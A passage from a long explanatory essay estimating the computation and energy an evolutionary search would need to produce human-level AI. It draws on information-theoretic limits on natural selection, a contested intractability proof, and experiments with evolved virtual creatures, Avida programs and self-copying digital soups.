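If the step to humans was hard by Carter's definition, it would take more than 5.7 billion years on average. The anchor covers about 600 million years, so a rerun would then need at least ten times as much computation, or 10^42 FLOP. The increase is larger for a search that begins with an ape. Simulating Winfield's 400 million hominid lives would take 190 EJ, but those lives cover only six million years. If the hard step fell within that period, the search would need to run about a thousand times as long and would take 190,000 EJ, more than 300 years of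 the world's energy use.

The true penalties could be far larger than these minimums, because the fossil record would show the same dates whether a step takes 6 billion years on average or 6 trillion.

A computer simulation of evolution, however, doesn't have to stop when the Sun gets too hot. If intelligence requires four hard steps that each take 50 billion years on average, and planets stay habitable for 5 billion years, only about one planet in 260,000 would complete all four in time. Researchers who started again after every failure would have to simulate about 260,000 planetary lifetimes. A single simulation left running would finish after an average of 200 billion simulated years, or 40 planetary lifetimes.

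Multiplying the computation needed for one Earth by the number of failed planets can therefore give an enormous overestimate. But extending a failed simulation saves no computation if it has reached a dead end, such as a nervous system that can never support human-level thought. Researchers would have to recognise the wrong turn and restart from a population saved before it.

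## How much cheaper than natural selection an artificial search could be

Researchers would have other advantages over natural selection besides being able to save a population and go back to it. Shulman and Bostrom list several inefficiencies in how natural selection produced intelligence, and they think engineers could avoid them fairly easily.

### Waste that engineers could avoid

Much of natural selection had nothing to do with intelligence. Parasites evolve ways past an animal's immune system, the immune system evolves new defences, and after a lot of selection neither side may be better off. Selection also acted on digestion, temperature control and the other chemical processes that keep an animal alive.

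Selection on brains often worked against intelligence too. A cleverer animal may use more energy or take longer to mature, and these disadvantages can outweigh the benefits. If most animals die within weeks, they have little time to benefit from being able to learn. When selection for intelligence is weak, useful mutations spread slowly, which delays any improvements that depend on them.

Under natural selection, the same lethal mutations keep arising and killing their carriers. A program could record which changes had always been fatal and stop trying them. It could also use the fact that similar mutations tend to have similar effects.

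A population can get stuck at a local optimum, a design that every small change makes worse even though larger changes could lead to much better ones. Engineers who noticed this could temporarily make larger changes, or reward each small improvement through a series of gradually harder tests.

Shorter tests might save the most computation. Shulman and Bostrom think an adequate test could use far less computation than simulating a brain for its whole life. Judging a candidate on an hour of problem-solving instead of thirty years of living would cut the computation per test by a factor of about 260,000. But this wouldn't work for a candidate that needed years of learning before it could attempt the problems.

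### Savings of 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude

For all Shulman and Bostrom knew, the total saving could be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. Here is what each would do to the evolution anchor of 10^41 FLOP, at 10^12 FLOP per joule:

| Saving | Computation left (FLOP) | Energy | Equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10^41 | 10^11 EJ | 170 million years of world energy use |
| 5 orders of magnitude | 10^36 | 10^6 EJ | 1,700 years of world energy use |
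| 10 orders of magnitude | 10^31 | 10 EJ | 6 days of world energy use |
| 25 orders of magnitude | 10^16 | 10,000 joules | 10 seconds on one AI chip |

The last row can't be right for human-equivalent AI. On Carlsmith's central estimate, 10^16 FLOP would run one human-sized brain for ten seconds, which is hardly enough to test a finished design. A thirty-year life takes 10^24 FLOP, so a search could save at most 17 orders of magnitude if it ran one candidate for that long, and at most 11 if it ran a million.

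A reduction of 25 orders of magnitude makes more sense when applied to Shulman and Bostrom's own figures. Their most detailed neuron model gives a total of 4 × 10^51 FLOP, so the reduction would leave 4 × 10^26 FLOP, about twenty times the estimated computation for training GPT-4. About ten of the 25 orders would come from switching to the neuron model that needs the least computation, and the other fifteen would have to come from a better search.

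The evolution anchor already leaves out everything before the first neurons, so skipping the chemistry that bacteria evolved earlier doesn't lower the estimate any further.

### How many bits selection can gain in a generation

Another way to judge the waste is to compare the computation with the amount of information gained through selection. The geneticist Motoo Kimura was among the first to treat natural selection as a way of obtaining information about the environment, according to *On Non-Random Mating, Adaptive Evolution, and Information Theory*. Biologists who take this approach measure the information in bits, each of which can rule out half the remaining possibilities.

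In *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, Yudkowsky gives the example of two parents who have 16 children. If the population stays the same size, on average only two of those children can become parents themselves. Going from 16 to two takes three halvings, so selection can supply at most 3 bits per generation, regardless of population size.

The human genome holds 750 megabytes, or 6 billion bits. At one bit per generation, selection would need 6 billion generations to set them all. Winfield's table lists only about 1.25 billion generations of our multi-celled ancestors, enough for 160 megabytes. The 400,000 hominid generations could have added 50 kilobytes, about the size of a plain-text file of 8,000 words.

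Sex may make selection much faster. If two useful mutations appear in different asexual individuals, their descendants compete, and the winning line usually has to evolve the other mutation again. With sex, a child can inherit both. MacKay (2002) covers this advantage in a chapter of his information theory textbook. An asexual population gains about one bit of information per generation, while the most a sexual population can gain grows with the square root of the number of genetic sites, according to *The contribution of statistical physics to evolutionary biology* (2011).

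If each of the genome's 6 billion bits counts as a site, MacKay's bound for sexual populations, the square root of the number of sites, is about 77,000 bits per generation. At that rate, selection could set the whole genome in roughly 77,000 generations, or little more than a million years for hominids. This is far too fast to be realistic. The bound comes from a simple model in which each gene contributes independently to fitness, but real genes affect one another, and accidents kill fit and unfit animals alike. The bound is so high that it hardly limits what hominid evolution could have discovered.

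Mutation also limits how much information a population can keep. If each letter of DNA mutates with probability μ per generation, selection can maintain at most about 1/μ letters without sexual reproduction and perhaps 1/μ² with it. In humans, μ is roughly one in 100 million, so an asexual species with that mutation rate could maintain at most about 100 million letters, or 25 megabytes at two bits per letter.

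Yudkowsky also arrived at 25 megabytes as the maximum amount of meaningful DNA in a human. In the comments under *Surely the cumulative power of natural selection is beyond human intelligence?*, a reader objected that he had confused a bit of selection, which rules out half the possibilities, with a binary digit stored in DNA. The objection is fair, and the limit for a sexual species is vastly higher anyway. A rough calculation in *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?* (2025) gives at least 49 megabytes of information that helps humans reproduce, about twice Yudkowsky's maximum.

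In *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022) proved a more general bound on the information gained per generation. They also found that selection needs the least variation in fitness per bit when it acts weakly on each of many sites. This favours traits that depend on many genes with small effects.

If selection gained all 49 megabytes, or about 390 million bits, after the first neurons appeared, the evolution anchor would come to about 3 × 10^32 FLOP per bit. Current chips would need around 260 EJ per bit, which is the energy the world uses in five months.

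One reason for this waste is that natural selection keeps the result of a test only if it changes the species' gene pool, and most tests leave no record. A computer could store every result and use it to choose the next test. In a forum comment, Goetz calculates that a breeder who divides *n* organisms into pairs and learns which of each pair is fitter gains n/2 bits per generation. For the anchor's 10^21 worms, that would be 5 × 10^20 bits, enough to fill 80 billion human genomes. Many of the results would be redundant, so the amount of useful information would be much smaller.

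Ogbunugafor, Mian and colleagues (2022) designed a Bayesian algorithm of this kind to learn which genotype is best. It revises its probabilities after each observation and chooses informative samples of the population. They compared it with a simple model of natural selection, which they treated as an algorithm for the same task.

These calculations suggest that a search could use far fewer than 10^21 animals at a time, but they don't show how few would be enough. Rare useful mutations take longer to appear in a small population, and more of them disappear by chance.

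### The physical minimum is almost nothing

At room temperature, the Landauer limit is about 3 × 10^-21 joules per bit erased. Erasing 6 billion bits, as many as the human genome holds, would take at least 2 × 10^-11 joules. A current AI chip uses that much energy on about twenty arithmetic operations. Winfield's corrected figure for our direct ancestors, 790 EJ, is about 4 × 10^31 times this minimum, and his upper bound for all life is about 3 × 10^41 times the minimum.

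Even if every bit required energy again in each of the 400 million hominids, the minimum energy needed would be less than a hundredth of a joule.

This doesn't mean that a low-energy method exists, because the Landauer limit is the minimum energy needed to erase a bit and doesn't include the energy needed to discover what the bit's value should be. Opening a safe with a six-digit code takes one attempt if you know the code, but can take up to a million if you don't. For a genome of 6 billion bits, the number of possible versions is 1.8 billion digits long.

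Evolution can't have searched the possible genomes blindly. Eric Baum, whom Shulman and Bostrom cite, very roughly estimated that between 10^30 and 10^40 creatures have ever lived, a negligible fraction of the number of possible genomes. Selection worked because partly successful designs survived better than failures, which gave later generations something to improve. Each creature's life was a test of its design, and nearly all the energy went into these tests. A practical search has to use less energy per test or learn more from each one, and the Landauer limit doesn't show how to do either.

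### What one test reveals

A fitness test produces a single score. If the candidate has a billion weights, the score doesn't show which of them helped and which did harm. Gradient descent gets much more information from a run by working backwards through the network from the error to calculate the effect of each weight. This backward pass takes about twice as much computation as running the network forwards, so the two passes together take about as much as three forward runs.

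To get the same numbers by trial, a program could run the network once as it is, then once more for each weight, with only that weight changed. The toy robot with four weights would need five runs, hardly more computation than gradient descent. A network with a billion weights would need about a billion runs, or about 300 million times as much computation as gradient descent.

Evolution can change all the weights at once and keep the changes that help, without measuring the effect of each one. But most of a random change is in directions that don't help. In a network with *N* weights, it typically moves only about 1/√N as far in the best direction as a gradient step of the same size. With a billion weights, that is about 1/30,000 as far.

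The rest of the movement can do harm. Suppose the error equals R², where *R* is the distance from the ideal weights. After a random step of length *s* that happens to point slightly the right way, the error is about

R² − 2Rs/√N + s²

The best step length is R/√N, which reduces the error by only R²/N. The number of tests needed for the same progress therefore grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights. In this simple case, gradient descent can reach the ideal weights in one well-chosen step, however many weights there are.

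In real networks, many weights may hardly matter, or may matter only in combination, so evolution's disadvantage can be much smaller than *N*. Gradient descent also works only if the error changes smoothly with the weights and the computer can trace each weight's effect. No one can calculate from an animal's death how a small change in each of its genes would have affected its survival. Evolution can also make changes that have no gradient, such as adding a new part to a network.

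Where gradient descent works, it can easily reduce the computation needed by more than Shulman and Bostrom's smallest saving of five orders of magnitude. But using it means abandoning artificial evolution for the design route.

### Leaving most of the work to learning

Evolution didn't have to set the connections of a human brain one by one. Byrnes (2021), in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, points out that the genome is less than a gigabyte, while the neocortex has more than 100 trillion synapses. Storing just one bit per synapse would take 12.5 terabytes, about 17,000 times what the genome can hold.

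Byrnes later added that synapses are an unreliable measure of information, since 100 trillion of them in a perfectly regular grid would store nothing. He still thinks people learn almost everything they know during their lives, so selection mainly had to find a brain that could learn. A person who retained one bit per second would gain about a billion bits by age thirty, while selection on an asexual species with a similar lifespan might gain one or two bits in that time.

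Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan argued in 1987 that learning can also make the evolutionary search easier. Suppose an animal benefits only if 20 switches in its brain are all set correctly. If the genes set them all at random, about one animal in a million gets them right, and an animal with 19 correct does no better than one with none.

If an animal's genes set ten switches correctly and leave the other ten to learning, the animal can find the right combination in about 1,000 tries during its life. A relative with eleven switches set correctly needs only about 500 tries, so it benefits sooner. Selection can then favor small improvements, whereas before it depended on a one-in-a-million accident.

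The disadvantage is the one that Winfield and Cotra both expected: each fitness test has to last long enough to include the learning.

### Engineers in place of the outer search

Byrnes uses this division of labour to argue that people probably won't evolve human-level AI. He distinguishes an outer algorithm, which searches, from the inner algorithm that it finds. Natural selection was the outer algorithm and the human brain was the inner one. Treating gradient descent as the outer algorithm and the trained network as the inner one may be misleading.

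He prefers to compare the genome to the code that programmers write. A child's learning then corresponds to training, and an adult to the trained network. The programmers take the place of natural selection because they write the learning algorithm.

He expects this partly because automated search works best for programs that are extremely complicated but need little computation to run. A program that recognises photographs, for example, needs a mass of detail about trucks and trees, but a computer can run it thousands of times per second. A learning algorithm, by contrast, usually relies on fairly simple principles, but one run can occupy a supercomputer for weeks. Byrnes wrote in 2021 that people had invented every well-known learning algorithm, leaving only some settings to automated search.

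Long runs would also give the outer search very little information. Byrnes thought that if each candidate took months to learn about the world, the search might gain only dozens of bits during a project. That is enough to adjust a few settings in a human design but probably not to invent a new one. Gaining the 50 kilobytes of the hominid stage would take 33,000 years at one bit per generation and one month per generation.

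An evolved AI might also be inefficient to run. Suppose it needed to sort a list, but its designers had built it entirely from matrix multiplications. Evolution might produce a way to sort by multiplying matrices, which would be much slower than an ordinary sorting routine. Byrnes expects such a black box to run perhaps orders of magnitude slower than a system whose designers understood what it was doing. If so, every fitness test would use more energy, and so would the finished AI.

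All this makes evolution look like a poor choice for anyone who can design a good enough learning algorithm, but it doesn't show that people can design one. On that point Byrnes relied on the record of engineering, in which people have usually copied nature by working out how it does something, as they did with wings. He allowed for exceptions, such as GPT-3's ability to pick up some information from its input as it ran, which came from training and not from a programmer's code. He doubted that this was the right kind of learning for human-level AI, but didn't rule out an automated search producing something better.

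### Would a cheap world be good enough?

Most of the hoped-for reduction in computation depends on replacing the natural environment with something simpler. Shulman and Bostrom consider a sceptic who says that general intelligence can evolve only in a world much like the one our ancestors lived in. Natural selection took place in a physical world that already existed, but a computer would have to simulate one. Robots could use the real world instead, but they would have to evolve in real time, and repeating the important developments might take millions of years.

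Shulman and Bostrom think the best environment for evolving intelligence is probably not the one that imitates nature most closely. Engineers could design an environment that rewards abstract reasoning and problem-solving rather than quick reflexes or excellent eyesight.

Much of nature's detail is probably unnecessary, but it is harder to know in advance which details can be left out. If the test is a fixed set of puzzles, the search may produce something that is good only at those puzzles. Competition against rivals that keep improving would prevent this, but Winfield thought such rivals were what would make artificial ecosystems require so much computation and energy. The race between parasites and immune systems seems unnecessary for evolving a mind, but competition between animals trying to outwit each other may have been what made intelligence useful. Nobody can say how much computation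 simpler tests would really save until someone evolves general intelligence in a simple world.

### A claimed proof that human-like AI is out of reach

*Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) claims to prove that learning human-like cognition from data is intractable, whatever method researchers use. If the proof is correct, a more efficient search would still need an astronomical amount of computation.

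They accept that human thinking is a form of computation, which other critics of AI deny. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), for example, argues that human-level AI is impossible because mathematics can't adequately model the systems it would have to reproduce. If that is right, no search on a computer would produce human-level AI, however much computation it used.

The proof by van Rooij and colleagues concerns an imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can collect perfect records of human behaviour. Each record pairs a situation with something a person might do in it. The engineer has to find a program, no longer than a given size *K*, that satisfies

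Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

Here A(s) is what the program does in situation *s*, B_s is the set of things people might do in it, *B* is the set of all possible behaviours, and *n* is the number of bits needed to describe a situation. If there are 1,000 possible behaviours and people might choose any of 50, a random guess would be right 5 per cent of the time. The program has to beat that rate by a margin, ε(n), which can shrink as situations become more complex, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of *n*.

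These terms are generous to the engineer. The records contain no errors, a suitable program exists, and the engineer can use any method, including ones nobody has invented. The engineer also doesn't have to succeed every time.

"Intractable" here means that, on assumptions computer scientists generally accept, no method can handle every case in a time that grows only as a fixed power of *n*. If the work doubled with each extra bit, a 100-bit situation would take about 10^30 operations, which would use around 1 EJ on current chips. A 120-bit situation would take more energy than the world uses in 2,000 years.

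The proof starts from a puzzle that the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara had already shown to be intractable. The solver receives pairs of questions and yes-or-no answers, with a guarantee that either a short, efficient program can answer every question correctly or no program of that length can do noticeably better than guessing. The solver must find out which is true.

Suppose Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method. Anyone could run it several times on the puzzle's data and test the resulting programs on new questions. If any of them did better than guessing, a perfect program must exist, and if none did, a perfect program almost certainly doesn't exist. The method would therefore solve an intractable puzzle quickly, so van Rooij and colleagues conclude that no such method can exist.

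*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) replies that the proof changes the problem halfway through. The engineer was supposed to learn from human behaviour, but the puzzle can contain almost any data that a computer can generate efficiently. A method that fails on the puzzle might therefore still work on human behaviour. The proof shows only that no method can learn everything, which computer scientists have known for decades.

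Guerzhoy points out that, by the same reasoning, it would be intractable to learn to label the photographs in ImageNet, a standard image collection, or even to separate dark images from bright ones. Yet neural networks succeeded on ImageNet years ago. These tasks are possible because their data have structure. Human behaviour has structure too. Chess players, for example, follow the rules of chess. Researchers can also choose a learning method that suits the structure, as they did when they designed networks for images.

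A defender of the theorem might answer that people can carry out almost any algorithm with pen and paper, so human behaviour could include cases as hard as the puzzle. Guerzhoy doubts that people follow arbitrary algorithms in practice. He adds that learning might become much easier if the records included people's intermediate notes. Leaving out essential information could make prediction impossible, but that wouldn't show that human thinking is hard to learn. He doesn't claim to have proved that learning human-like cognition is tractable.

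His criticism seems decisive against the proof as published. To repair the proof, someone would need to describe human behaviour mathematically and prove that this particular behaviour is hard to learn.

Even a repaired version of the theorem might not apply to artificial evolution, because it requires Dr. Ingenia to reproduce what people do, while a fitness test can reward solving a problem in a way no person would. Natural selection produced human minds with a limited amount of computation and no human behaviour to copy. If Cotra's estimate of that computation is roughly right and Earth wasn't exceptionally lucky, a search of about 10^41 FLOP can be enough.

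## What experiments with evolved robots and digital organisms have achieved

Nobody has run an evolutionary search remotely as large as 10^41 FLOP. Most searches so far would fit on one PC or a small cluster. But unlike the estimates, they show what a known amount of computing produced.

### Virtual creatures that swim and walk

In 1994, the computer-graphics researcher Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures made of jointed blocks. Each creature's genome described its body and its "brain", a network of simple functions that turned signals from joint, touch and light sensors into muscle forces. A simulator put the creature in water or on land and scored how well it moved over about ten seconds. The best fifth of each population of 300 survived to breed. A run of 100 generations took about three hours on 32 processors of a Connection Machine CM-5, a parallel supercomputer.

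The winners, none of which Sims had designed, included swimming snakes, paddlers with flippers and a kind of inchworm. Some could follow a light.

Taylor and Massey, in *Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies and Controllers*, describe repeating the work in 1999 and early 2000 on ordinary PCs, mostly with 400 MHz processors. A run with 300 creatures and 50 to 100 generations took four to eight hours on a single PC. Many of their swimmers were also snake-like, and others moved like corkscrews.

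The fitness test caused more trouble than expected. When it rewarded creatures for how far their centre of mass moved, some gave one hard push and coasted to a halt. Others started folded up and then unfolded in one direction, which moved the centre of mass without the creature going anywhere. These tricks beat almost everything else in the early generations, and the population often got stuck because no small mutation could turn a single push into a repeated stroke.

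Taylor and Massey kept adjusting the test. They also often looked at a run after a few generations and continued it only if the creatures seemed interesting or unusual. They therefore did some of the selecting themselves, and the four to eight hours exclude the runs they abandoned.

### Stepping stones to a logic function

In *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003) evolved computer programs instead of bodies. Their system, Avida, holds up to 3,600 programs that copy themselves with occasional errors, and each new copy replaces a neighbour or its parent. A program that performs a logic operation on numbers from its environment gets more processing time, so it can copy itself faster.

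The hardest of the nine operations was EQU ("equals"), which compares two 32-bit strings and outputs a 1 wherever they match. The only logic instruction was NAND, which gives 0 if both inputs are 1 and otherwise gives 1. EQU takes at least five NANDs, plus instructions to move the data. Performing one of the simplest operations doubled a program's speed, and performing EQU multiplied it by 32.

The researchers started 50 populations from a handwritten program that could copy itself but do no logic. They ran each for about 16,000 generations, and 23 of them evolved the logic function EQU. In another 50 populations they rewarded only EQU, and none evolved it. The second group tested more programs than the first because its programs stayed smaller and reproduced faster. It tested more than a billion different programs in total, about 40 times as many as the first group tested for each success.

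No particular simpler function was essential for evolving EQU. It evolved in 46 per cent of populations when the researchers rewarded all the simpler functions, and still evolved in 34 per cent when they stopped rewarding one or two of them.

They also traced one successful lineage mutation by mutation. EQU appeared at the 111th step, and 18 of those steps made the program worse. The step just before EQU broke the program's ability to do NAND and cut its fitness by more than half. When the researchers undid that mutation in the program that first performed EQU, EQU disappeared. A search that saved computation by deleting every candidate worse than its parent would have eliminated this lineage.

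Lenski and colleagues expected some readers to complain that they had "stacked the deck" by rewarding simpler functions that lead to EQU. They replied that evolutionary theory requires this, since complex features evolve from simpler ones that were already useful. That is a good answer for biology, but it leaves engineers with a problem. The researchers could list every simple logic function in order of difficulty, and could write EQU themselves in 19 instructions, but nobody has a similar list of steps from walking to reasoning.

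### Bodies for icy ground

In *Environmental Influence on the Evolution of Morphological Complexity in Machines*, Auerbach and Bongard (2014) tested whether harder surroundings produce more complex bodies. Their creatures had to cross slippery blocks, which they could do only by reaching into the gaps and pushing. The experiment used 49 combinations of block height and spacing, with flat ground for comparison.

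Each creature consisted of an evolved shape and its mirror image, joined by two motorised hinges. Six numbers controlled the hinges, so there was almost no brain to evolve. The researchers measured complexity by how much the angles on the body's surface varied.

At first, the icy worlds produced bodies no more complex than flat ground did. When selection also favoured simplicity, so that complex shapes survived only if they were useful enough, many of the icy worlds produced more complex bodies than flat ground. A harder world had this effect only if the creatures could make some progress in it. Where the gaps were wide and deep, creatures fell in and got trapped, and simpler bodies evolved.

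The 100 CPU-years that Winfield cited for this work covered at least 19,600 separate runs. There were 100 runs for each icy world and 100 matching runs on flat ground, and the whole set was run twice, once without the preference for simplicity and once with it. A run averaged about 45 hours on one CPU, only four or five times as long as Winfield's ten-hour workstation run.

### Bodies that learn

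In the experiments described so far, each candidate was born with its behaviour fixed. Gupta, Savarese and colleagues (2021), in *Embodied intelligence via learning and evolution*, evolved only the body and left the behaviour to learning. Each new creature started with a neural network with random weights and practised controlling its limbs for five million rounds. Its score at the end of training was its fitness. Offspring inherited the parent's body, with a mutation, but nothing the parent had learned.

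The system used a population of 576 creatures. Over about ten generations, it trained 4,000 bodies out of roughly 10^18 possible ones, which took under 16 hours on 1,152 CPUs. The creatures had to cross flat ground, cross rough ground, or push a box to a target over rough ground.

Average fitness doubled or tripled, depending on the task. Within ten generations, successful lineages learned in half the time, although the researchers never rewarded fast learning. Later bodies were more stable and wasted less energy, which made them easier to control. The researchers then trained the best bodies from each world on eight new tasks. Bodies that had evolved to push boxes over rough ground did better on seven of the eight than those from flat ground.

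This is the best experimental support for relying mostly on learning. It also combines evolution with human design, because people chose the network's structure and the training method, and evolution did not change the learning algorithm.

### The energy price of a small step

These researchers published their hardware and running times but no energy figures, so the energy estimates below are new. They are based on assumed power draws of 100 watts for the PC and for each CM-5 processor, 25 watts for each CPU in the ice experiments, and 500 watts for every 72 CPUs in the learning experiment. Any of these estimates could be several times too high or too low.

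| Experiment | Size of one run | Computing time | Energy per run | Energy per candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sims's creatures (1994) | 300 creatures, 100 generations | 3 hours on 32 processors | 35 million J | 1,200 J |
| Repeat on a PC (1999–2000) | 300 creatures, 50 to 100 generations | 4 to 8 hours | 1.4 to 2.9 million J | 100 J |
| Bodies for icy ground (2014) | Average of 19,600 runs | 45 CPU-hours | 4 million J | – |
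| Bodies that learn (2021) | 4,000 bodies, about 10 generations | 16 hours on 1,152 CPUs | 460 million J | 115,000 J |

The 100 joules per creature on a PC is close to the 90 joules per test in Winfield's workstation example. Testing a body that learns took more than a thousand times as much energy, on hardware about twenty years newer, because the body needed so much practice. Simulating a thirty-year human life, at roughly 10^12 joules, would take almost nine million times as much energy as testing the body that learns.

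Lenski and colleagues reported using a cluster of 64 Pentium III processors but not how long the runs took, so the energy estimate for EQU is more of a guess. Each population executed about 10^10 Avida instructions. If each instruction took 1,000 operations on a processor doing a billion operations per second, a run would last about three hours and use about a million joules at 100 watts. Just under half the runs succeeded, so evolving EQU once would take a little over two million joules, about what a one-kilowatt heater uses in 40 minutes.

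Small steps take little energy, but the total needed to reach a human mind depends much more on how the energy per step changes from one step to the next. Suppose a mind takes a long series of steps and the first uses as much energy as evolving EQU. A year of the world's energy would be enough for about 250 trillion steps if every step used the same amount, about 320 if each used 10 per cent more than the last, and only 48 if each used twice as much as the last.

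We can't tell from the experiments which of these is closest to the truth. Their tasks differ, and we have no common scale for measuring how many steps towards intelligence crossing ice or comparing strings of bits represents. Fitting a line through the table would be even less justified than Winfield's extrapolation from a single robot. A longer series of steps within one system would help, but most systems stop producing further steps.

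### Why complexity levels off

In 2014, Winfield admitted that the most complex robots evolved in more than 20 years were "not very complex". Progress since then hasn't removed the problem. Most artificial evolutionary systems reach a plateau in complexity, according to *Exploring Flow-Lenia Universes with a Curiosity-driven AI Scientist* (2025), a study of lifelike patterns in a simulated world.

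The researchers' choices account for some of these plateaus. Avida rewarded only nine functions, so a program that could do all nine could earn nothing for a new one. Gupta and colleagues allowed at most ten limbs, because more limbs would have needed more practice than they had the computation to run. Auerbach and Bongard's creatures always had two hinges, whatever shapes they evolved. More computation or a richer world could raise these limits, so these plateaus aren't evidence that evolution itself stops producing new abilities.

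Local optima are another cause, as with the creatures that gave one push and stopped. Learning seems to help. In *The Effects of Learning in Morphologically Evolving Robot Systems* (2021), the best robots that evolved without learning got stuck at a local optimum, all with much the same body, made only of hinges. Robots that also learned evolved more varied bodies.

A more radical remedy is to stop rewarding progress towards the goal. Quanta Magazine's *Computers Evolve a New Path Toward Human Intelligence* describes how Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman evolved controllers for virtual robots in a maze. When they selected robots for ending up close to the exit, only 3 of 40 runs produced a robot that got out, because the robots drove into dead ends that pointed towards the exit. When they selected robots for behaving differently from the others, 39 of 40 runs succeeded. If they started again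 after every failure, they would need about 13 runs per success with the first method and just over one with the second.

A search for novelty soon reaches the exit of a maze because there are few places to visit. In a larger space, such a search could produce new behaviour forever without coming near the behaviour people want. Stanley and others later tried to keep some direction in the search by evolving the problems along with the solutions. Their program POET bred two-legged robots and obstacle courses together and sometimes moved robots between courses. One robot had learned to cross flat ground by dragging a knee. After training on a course with tree stumps, where it had to walk upright, it crossed the flat ground much faster.

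### What "open-ended" evolution would mean

Researchers in artificial life, the field that builds lifelike systems in computers, call evolution open-ended if it keeps producing new things without settling into a stable state. Life on Earth is the usual example. Stanley hopes for an algorithm that would still be doing something interesting after a billion years.

Researchers don't agree on an exact definition of open-ended evolution. *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (2025) describes some versions that require endless variety and others that require endless growth in complexity. The difference matters when estimating the computation and energy needed to evolve human-equivalent AI, because a simulated world that produced a new kind of beetle every day would have endless variety but might never produce anything more intelligent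 than a beetle.

Several kinds of measurement are in use:

- **Evolutionary activity**, which Mark Bedau and Norman Packard introduced in the 1990s, tracks which new components of a system last. If they last longer than they would by chance, selection is probably favouring them.
- **Compression** measures how small a file can describe the system. Simple repeating patterns compress well and complicated ones don't, but random noise compresses worst of all.
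- **Novelty and learnability** require that an observer can't fully predict what comes next but gets better at predicting it after seeing more. As *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) notes, this rules out television static, but the answer then depends on who is watching.

A rise in complexity needs to be compared with what chance alone would produce. When Auerbach and Bongard ran their system with random selection, it produced more complex bodies than selection for movement had in any of their worlds, partly because the randomly selected lineages had been through more rounds of mutation. They could show that selection for movement had added complexity only after they matched the number of rounds.

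None of these measures tests intelligence. A system could do well on all of them indefinitely without helping us estimate how much more computation a human-level mind would take.

### Self-copying programs from random code

Most digital evolution begins with a program that someone wrote. Tierra, an early system described in *Evolving Multi-cellular Artificial Life*, started in 1989 from a handwritten program that copied itself byte by byte. In *Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, 2024), a team from Google and the University of Chicago showed that self-copying programs can also arise from random code, with no fitness test. The team filled a "soup" with random programs, joined them in pairs, ran each pair as one program and split the result in two. Eventually a program appeared that overwrote its partners with copies of itself, and its descendants took over the soup. The team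 had not seen this happen in one very simple programming language, even though self-copying programs are possible in it.

*BFF* (Knierim, Versari and colleagues, 2026), by a group that includes some of the 2024 researchers, reports a simpler explanation than the obvious one, which is that the interactions had gradually built up a self-copier. The group used a new detector that could spot the first self-copier before it spread, and compared the 64-byte programs in the soup with random programs of the same length.

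| Method | Average number of programs tested before the first self-copier |
|---|---|
| Random bytes | 29 million |
| Soup of interacting programs | 5 million |
| Random bytes, half of them working instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with the byte 64 added to the instructions | 94,000 |

The byte 64 helps because it can set the program's reading and writing positions exactly one program-length apart, ready for copying. The soup needed about 50 times as many programs as the last method. The paper's figure is 25, apparently because it compares the number of programs with the number of interactions, each of which tests two programs. The interactions were still necessary for a self-copier to spread, but they weren't an especially good way to find one.

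The table also shows that knowing which bytes do something, and where the copy has to go, cut the search by a factor of 300 compared with random bytes. Random drawing works here only because a minimal copying routine is tiny. If a program needs ten more exact bytes, the odds of drawing it at random fall by a factor of 256^10, or about 10^24, so anything much more complex has to evolve in stages.

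Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026), in *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, studied what happens after programs begin copying themselves. They started with 524,288 random programs of 32 bytes each, divided among 32 niches. Each niche had a different algebra task, such as computing a quadratic or cubic polynomial. Programs that gave correct answers were more likely to interact with others, but they still had to copy themselves.

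Over a million rounds, programs evolved that could both copy themselves and solve algebra problems. The first successful self-copiers needed all 32 bytes for copying, and as they spread, the number of solved problems fell. More compact self-copiers then took over, which left room for the algebra. When the researchers removed the instruction that made compact copying easy, another compact method evolved, but much more slowly. Without problems to solve, this method failed to take over within ten million rounds.

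Populations that worked on one hard polynomial in isolation consistently failed, even when the researchers gave credit for partial progress. Solutions to hard problems evolved reliably only when about one interaction in 20 could involve a partner from any niche, which let code from easier problems spread to harder ones. This agrees with the Avida result and suggests that partial credit on a hard problem may not substitute for having easier problems in the same system.

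A million rounds with 524,288 programs comes to about half a trillion tests, most of them on near-copies of programs already tested. Running that many tests is practical for 32-byte programs. If each test were a thirty-year human life using 10^12 joules, the same number of tests would take more than 500,000 EJ, or nearly 900 years of the world's energy use.

### Searches that use AI models

Researchers can also use a neural network to score simulations on whether they keep producing anything new, and then search for those that score well. *Directing Open-Ended Evolution in Artificial Life via Multi-Scale Path Divergence* (2026) describes such scores as effective at driving the search, but as black boxes with no link to physical theories of complexity. It proposes a measure based on how a system differs from itself when viewed at different scales of space and time.

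Using a neural network as the judge could avoid many wasted tests, especially if the network has already learned from people what looks interesting. But running the network adds computation to every test, and a pattern that looks new in a picture is not necessarily better at solving problems. *Adaptive Exploration in Lenia with Intrinsic Multi-Objective Ranking* (2025), which ranks simulated lifeforms on several built-in goals, reports a diverse population but claims only that the method "may enable sustained innovation".

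*TerraLingua* (2026) instead puts the AI inside the world, as agents run by large language models. The agents choose their own activities without a set goal. Such a world may go on producing new behaviour for longer than one that starts from random code. But the agents can already use language because their models learned it from human writing, so we can't use the experiment to estimate how much computation and energy it would take to evolve that ability from scratch.

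## Evolutionary search in current AI development

AI developers already use evolutionary search, though for smaller tasks than producing a mind. They start with a system that people designed and use the search to change one part of it, such as the structure of a neural network, its weights, or the program that surrounds it.

### Evolving the structure of a network

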